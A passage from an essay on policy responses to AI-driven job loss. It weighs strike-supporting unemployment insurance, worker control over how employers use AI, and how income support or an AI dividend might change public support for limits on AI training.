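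Workers may want control more than cash. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, complains that politicians have offered many ideas for taxing AI companies and compensating workers but few for giving workers a say in how employers use AI. The dockworkers did give up some control in return for a $29 million fund in 1960, but they kept their trade and their union, whereas a laid-off call-centre worker with a $1,000 cheque would have neither.

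### Support that helps workers organise

Income support could make workers more willing to fight, because people who are afraid of missing the rent may be too afraid to strike. Sterri and Skjelbred assume the opposite, that workers who suffer less will fight less. *Solidarity Insurance*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes paying unemployment benefits to workers who go on strike or protest against their employers. It would also cover people who quit because AI made their working conditions much worse. A call-centre worker with that insurance could refuse to train her replacement and still have money for food.

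This kind of support might strengthen the labour movement, but the movement would not necessarily want a limit on AI training. Its members would probably use their new power first against their own employers, as unions have done so far.

Some people who want AI to advance agree with Sterri and Skjelbred about what support would do. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* warns that if governments fail to help workers through the change, "we never reach the promised AI era at all", and therefore recommends retraining and support. Both sides rely on a prediction with little direct evidence behind it.

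There is also a strong case for helping workers regardless of how that affects the pace of AI, because people who lose their jobs will need money for food whether or not a limit on AI training passes. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will destroy does not justify failing to help people today.

Safety advocates who accept this can still choose carefully which kind of help to support. Better unemployment insurance would protect people who lose work without giving the rest of the public a reason to want faster AI. A dividend from AI shares could give them that reason, so advocates who support a dividend have more reason to ask that it come from a diversified fund.
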